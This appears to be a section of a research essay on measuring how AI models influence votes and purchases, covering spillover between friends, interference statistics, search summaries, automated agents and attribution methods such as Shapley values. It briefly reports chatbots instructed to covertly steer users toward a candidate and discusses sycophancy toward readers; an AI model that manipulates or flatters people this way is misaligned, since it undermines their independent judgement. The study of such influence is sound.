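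If sycophancy had been strong, Democrats and Republicans should have moved further apart, but the gap between them grew by only 0.03 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Views could have spread out for other reasons. For example, someone who had never thought about ranked-choice voting might have started in the middle of the scale and formed a definite opinion after learning how it works.

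Other findings suggest that models don't simply follow their readers. *Advising or Convincing?*, for example, reports covert steering. In the experiment by Lin and colleagues, chatbots instructed to support a candidate had a stronger effect on that candidate's opponents than on existing supporters, which would tend to bring the two groups closer together.

The most direct way to separate a common lean from sycophancy is to report results by people's starting views, because a lean moves both sides in the same direction and sycophancy moves them in opposite directions. Hewitt and colleagues did something similar by dividing participants by party and by initial opinion. The results still resembled those of the deliberative polls within these groups, so the models probably moved people with different politics in some of the same directions. Those shifts would add up across readers, even if shifts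 caused by sycophancy cancelled out.

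## What readers and automated systems pass on

Persuasion experiments usually measure only the person who talked to the chatbot. If she repeats its argument to her sister, the sister's vote may change too, but no researcher surveys the sister. Software also passes on what models write, sometimes to people who have never used a chatbot.

### Votes that spread between friends

The best evidence on how influence passes from one person to another predates chatbots. Facebook ran an experiment on every adult US user who visited the site on 2 November 2010, the day of the congressional elections (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012, *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*). About 60 million people saw a message that urged them to vote, linked to a list of polling places, and showed an "I Voted" button and pictures of up to six friends who had clicked it. A random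 611,000 saw the message without the pictures, and another 613,000 saw no message.

The researchers looked up 6.3 million of these users in public voting records, so they didn't have to rely on what people said about themselves. Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who saw the message with pictures than among those who saw nothing. The message without pictures made no measurable difference.

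To find out whether the effect spread, the researchers compared the friends of people who saw the message with the friends of people who didn't. They counted two users as close friends if their interaction on the site passed a cut-off applied to the whole sample. The average user had 149 friends, about ten of them close. Each close friend who saw the message raised a user's chance of voting by 0.224 percentage points. Other Facebook friends had no detectable effect on voting.

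Scaled up, these figures come to about 60,000 extra votes from people who responded to the message directly and 280,000 from their close friends. The direct effect has a standard error of 0.17 points, so the 95% confidence interval for the first number is roughly 9,000 to 110,000 votes. Bond and colleagues give no interval for the second. They ran simulations that kept the friendship network the same but reassigned the messages at random, and found that chance alone would usually produce a per-friend effect between −0.181 and 0.174 points. The observed effect lies outside that range, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the test doesn't show how far off 280,000 might be.

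Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, repeated the experiment at the 2012 presidential election, with 15 million users matched to voting records. This time they separated the banner at the top of the page from the stories in a user's feed about friends who had voted. Turnout was 0.17 points higher among people assigned to both than among those assigned to neither, a difference that chance could explain. Adjusting for whether each person had voted in 2010 raised the estimate to 0.24 points, with a confidence interval of 0.03 to 0.44. Each close friend assigned to the banner added 0.10 points.

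The voting records covered about 40% of registered voters, so the researchers divided by 0.40 to get national totals:

Direct votes = 0.0024 × 14.5 million ÷ 0.40 ≈ 90,000

Votes through close friends = 0.001 × 5 friends × 14.5 million ÷ 0.40 ≈ 180,000

The replication therefore supports the claim that friends account for most of the effect, but it found about two indirect votes for each direct one, instead of nearly five. The feed stories didn't spread to close friends, so whether influence spreads seems to depend on fairly small details of presentation.

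Applying either ratio to chatbots would be a mistake. The Facebook message was about whether to vote, not which side to choose, and it gave people a button for telling their friends. A chatbot's answer is private unless the reader mentions it. Assuming that two people followed each reader who changed her vote would raise the 20,000 votes in the referendum example to 60,000.

### Influence that reaches both groups

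Almost everyone in the 2010 experiment saw the message, including nearly all the friends of the people who didn't. By the study's estimate, close friends raised the average user's chance of voting by about 1.8 points. They must have had much the same effect on users in the group without a message. Comparing the two groups therefore shows the 0.39 points but not the 1.8, because friends raised turnout in both.

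Statisticians call this interference: one person's treatment affects another person's outcome. They have recognised the problem since at least 1916, according to *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014), and Halloran and Struchiner defined the main effects in 1995. Let Y(own, others) be a person's chance of voting, given whether she sees the message and whether everyone else does. One way to define the effects is:

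Direct effect = Y(yes, yes) − Y(no, yes)

Spillover effect = Y(no, yes) − Y(no, no)

Total effect = Y(yes, yes) − Y(no, no)

The spillover effect is the change in a person's outcome when everyone else's treatment changes and their own stays fixed, as defined in *Endogenous Interference in Randomized Experiments* (2024). The total effect is the sum of the direct and spillover effects, since Y(no, yes) cancels when they are added. For Facebook in 2010, the total is about 0.39 + 1.8, or 2.2 points.

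The usual comparison of users with non-users can miss a chatbot's influence entirely when users pass it on to non-users. For example, a researcher might give one partner in each of 1,000 couples a chatbot that leans toward option A. If the partners in each couple talk it over and always vote the same way, and the chatbot leads 40 couples to switch to A, it has moved 80 votes. But the partners who used it and the partners who didn't are equally likely to choose A.

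Without interference, each person has two possible outcomes, one with the treatment and one without. With interference, each person has one for every possible combination of treatments across the population, as Hu, Li and Wager (2021) point out in *Average Direct and Indirect Causal Effects under Interference*. Ten people have 1,024 combinations, so there is no longer a single obvious average effect to estimate. They solve this by defining the indirect effect of a person's treatment as the sum of the changes it causes in everybody else, averaged over the ways the others might have been treated. This is close to what a reach measure needs, because it attributes the sister's vote to the conversation that started the chain.

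Hu and colleagues prove that if an experimenter assigns treatment to each person independently at random, the average direct and indirect effects add up to the effect of slightly raising everyone's chance of treatment. One experiment can therefore estimate what a slightly wider rollout would do, but that effect may not scale up to switching the whole population at once. Estimates can also be very imprecise when many people affect one another.

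A provider could get closer by giving a new version to a different share of users in each town. The difference in outcomes between towns would then include the effects of what neighbours tell each other. *Spillover Effects in Experimental Data* (2020) uses the term "overall" effect for the effect of such a difference in treatment levels on a group's average outcome.

When everyone has been exposed to some extent, no clean comparison group remains. Research on the spread of words that ChatGPT uses unusually often has this problem. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* first found the words in 360,445 academic talks on YouTube. Speakers often read such talks from a script, which a chatbot may have helped to write, so the researchers also collected 1.4 million podcast episodes. But a podcast host who says "delve" may have picked it up from ChatGPT,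 a colleague or another podcast. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) found a moderate rise in unscripted speech for some of the words and suggests that models may be amplifying trends that had already begun. If so, comparing speech before and after ChatGPT's release would credit the model with changes that would have happened anyway.

### Software that reads model output

Many of the systems that use a model's output are programs. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, are probably the largest example. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) cites a figure of more than two billion users and notes that many may not realise they are reading AI-written text.

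Xu and colleagues sent Google 55,393 trending queries over 40 days in March and April 2026. Google showed summaries for 13.7% of them, but for 64.7% of those phrased as questions. The rate in Agarwal and Sen's experiment was 42%, and much of the difference is probably because they measured participants' own searches. Politically sensitive queries triggered summaries less often, so someone searching for the referendum may be less likely to see one than someone searching for a recipe.

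The researchers then split the summaries into 98,020 claims and checked each one against the pages its summary cited. The cited pages conflicted with 4.1% of the claims, and another 7.0% had no support in the text the researchers could retrieve. Some of the unsupported claims may be true, but a reader who assumes that the summary only repeats its sources will credit the sources with some claims that came from the model.

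The summaries also affect organisations that never use the model. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compares traffic to English Wikipedia articles with traffic to the same articles in other languages, and estimates that the summaries reduced traffic to the English articles by about 15%. The comparison isn't randomised, so some other event that affected only English readers could have contributed. But much of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from outside the United States or from searches that showed no summary, so the effect on searches that did show one is probably larger than 15%.

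Agarwal and Sen's randomised experiment avoids the first problem, but it can't detect every spillover, because Google kept showing the summaries to the rest of the public. If a travel site loses its visitors and closes, it disappears for participants both with and without the summaries.

Companies also use models to deal with suppliers and job applicants. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reports that Walmart has deployed agents from Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers. The paper's own results come from simulations, in which agents reached a deal 98.9% of the time but took about three rounds, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical benchmark. In hiring, a rejected applicant may never learn that a model read her CV. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) repeats a claim that roughly 90% of employers use AI tools to filter or rank candidates, but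 it qualifies the claim with "allegedly", so the number may not be reliable.

A model's influence also spreads through text on the web, but more slowly. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) examined 5.1 million web pages and corrected for errors in AI-detection software. They estimate that about 24% of the pages a crawler could collect in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. That share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since early 2025, up from 4.6 points a year in the two years before.

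Only 11.6% of pages on the best-connected sites contained such text, compared with 27.5% on the least connected sites, such as those of small businesses and local clubs, so people may encounter it less often than the 24% suggests. But developers collect web pages to train new models, so an obscure page can influence a later model even if hardly anyone reads it. A provider that withdraws a biased model can't withdraw the text the model has already written. The 24% covers all models together. Measuring one model's share of the influence would require training a later model twice, once with the earlier model's text and once without it.

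### How an automated link differs from a person

A person who reads a recommendation may ignore it, while a program may apply it every time. If 1,000 shoppers read that a certain laptop is best and 5% follow the advice, they buy 50 laptops. If 1,000 purchasing programs each buy whatever the model lists first, they buy 1,000. When software acts on the recommendation, there may also be no voluntary act at which to stop counting the model's influence, although a person did choose to set up the program.

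Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs*, argue that as software agents begin to buy from one another, models' recommendations will determine which companies those agents consider. They measured how stable the recommendations are, but did not measure any purchases between machines. In March 2025 they put 2,070 questions, written to sound like different kinds of consumer, such as bargain hunters and people worried about the environment, to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. For electric cars, all three models named Tesla among their first five suggestions in about 90% of answers. On average across ten topics, each model's most frequent suggestion appeared in 70% to 76% of its answers.

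These models are old, and a place in the top five does not always lead to a sale. Still, a human shopper can choose from the five by her own taste, while a program without its own selection criteria would turn a stable preference in the model into a stable pattern of orders.

Programs may also change what they pass on. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) found that shopping agents' choices shifted substantially when the experimenters changed the options' attributes or added persuasive cues. An agent that receives another model's recommendation may therefore follow it, or may choose differently because of persuasive text on the next page.

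Relaying text also changes it. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, gave a model a 195-word news story about a library renovation, asked it to share the important parts with another AI agent, and continued the chain for 100 steps. Of 26 details, an average of 8.8 survived, and most of the loss happened in the first 20 steps. Names and places tended to survive, while hedges, quotations and sources tended to disappear. Some cutting was to be expected given the instruction, and few real chains are that long. Readers rated the relayed texts as more credible than the originals, even though they learned less from them. A tentative claim could therefore persuade more people after several programs have relayed it.

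User counts include very little of the influence that readers and automated systems pass on. A recruitment company that screens 100,000 CVs through one API account may be counted as a single user, and the applicants aren't counted.

### A summariser with 1,000 readers

In a hypothetical case, a program uses one model to write a daily news summary for 1,000 voters, and 100 of them also chat with the model directly. Adding the two audiences gives 1,100, which counts those 100 people twice. Counting only direct users gives 100 people and one API account, which misses the other 900 voters.

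The effects of a summary and a chat can also overlap. With neutral text, each voter has a 50% chance of choosing option A. A slanted summary raises that chance by 2 percentage points, and a slanted chat raises it by 4. If a voter gets both, her chance still rises by 4 points, because the summary contains only what she has already heard in the chat.

| What leans toward A | Expected votes for A | Gain |
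|---|---|---|
| Neither | 500 | 0 |
| Only the chat | 504 | 4 |
| Only the summary | 520 | 20 |
| Both | 522 | 22 |

Adding the separate gains gives 24 votes, which counts the summary's effect on 100 people whom the chat had already moved. The total-effect comparison avoids this. A change to the model's weights slants both the chat and the summary, so the analyst subtracts the votes without the change (500) from the votes with it (522) and gets 22, without having to trace which route reached which voter. If the voters also talk to their families, the analyst can include the families' votes in both totals.

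The comparison doesn't determine how to divide the 22 votes between the summary and the chat. Removing the slant from the summary alone would reduce A's total by 18 votes, and removing it from the chat alone would reduce it by 2, which leaves 2 votes unassigned.

### Two models that give the same advice

The case is harder when the summariser can use either of two models from different companies. It uses the first unless that model is unavailable, then switches to the second. Both lean toward A, and we assume for simplicity that nobody chats with either directly. Removing only the first model changes nothing because the second gives the same advice, and removing only the second changes nothing because the summariser wasn't using it. Removing both reduces A's total by 20 votes.

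Philosophers illustrate this problem with two people who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. The same problem arises in *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025), which measures how much one moving agent restricts another. When two agents close in on a third from opposite sides, the third has no safe move left, but the measure gives each of the two a score of zero. The paper leaves such cases to measures of group responsibility.

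The zeros are correct as forecasts, since banning either model would have no effect on the vote, but they are misleading if read as shares of influence. They also depend on comparing the model with its absence. If the first company reversed its model's lean and the summariser kept using it, A would fall from 520 expected votes to 480, so the company can move 40 votes even though removing its model would move none. Recommendations for electric cars may be a real example of this duplication, given how often all three models named Tesla.

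The Shapley value, from game theory, divides the credit so that nothing is left over. It imagines the contributors arriving one at a time, credits each with whatever it adds on arrival, and averages over every possible order. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* gives the formula for contributor i among n:

Share of i = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

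The sum runs over every set S of other contributors, |S| is the number of contributors in S, and v is the effect a set produces by itself. Whichever of the two models comes first adds 20 votes and the other adds none, so each gets 10. In the chain with one model, the summary gets 19 votes and the chat gets 3, for a total of 22. The essay *Shapley values* (2019) recommends this method over asking what would have happened without each contributor, partly because the answers to that question are odd when several parties are involved.

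One serious weakness is that copying changes the shares, and models are easy to copy. *A Marketplace for Data* (2018) gives the example of two sellers with identical data. Each gets half the credit, but if one of them lists a second copy, that seller gets two-thirds. Similarly, a company could release the same weights under two names and raise its share of the 20 votes from 10 to about 13 without any change in what voters read.

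*Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) proves that two other methods resist this trick when copies add nothing new. The first measures what is lost when each contributor is left out, which again gives every model zero. The second, the Banzhaf value, averages what a contributor adds to every possible set of the others, with equal weight for each set. It gives each of the two models 10 votes, or 5 to each of the three if one company adds a copy. The company that copied still has 10, but the shares now add up to only 15 of the 20 votes.

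Shapley shares are also poor forecasts of what removing a model would change. If a regulator banned one of the two models because its share was 10 votes, the ban would change no votes. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) cautions that the number a responsibility measure assigns may have no meaning of its own, though it can still be used to rank causes by importance.

The calculation also needs the effect of every possible combination of contributors. Two models have four combinations, and twenty have more than a million. An experimenter can observe only a few of them. Somebody also has to decide whether the summariser's developer, the websites the summariser draws on and the readers count as contributors, and each addition can change everyone else's share.
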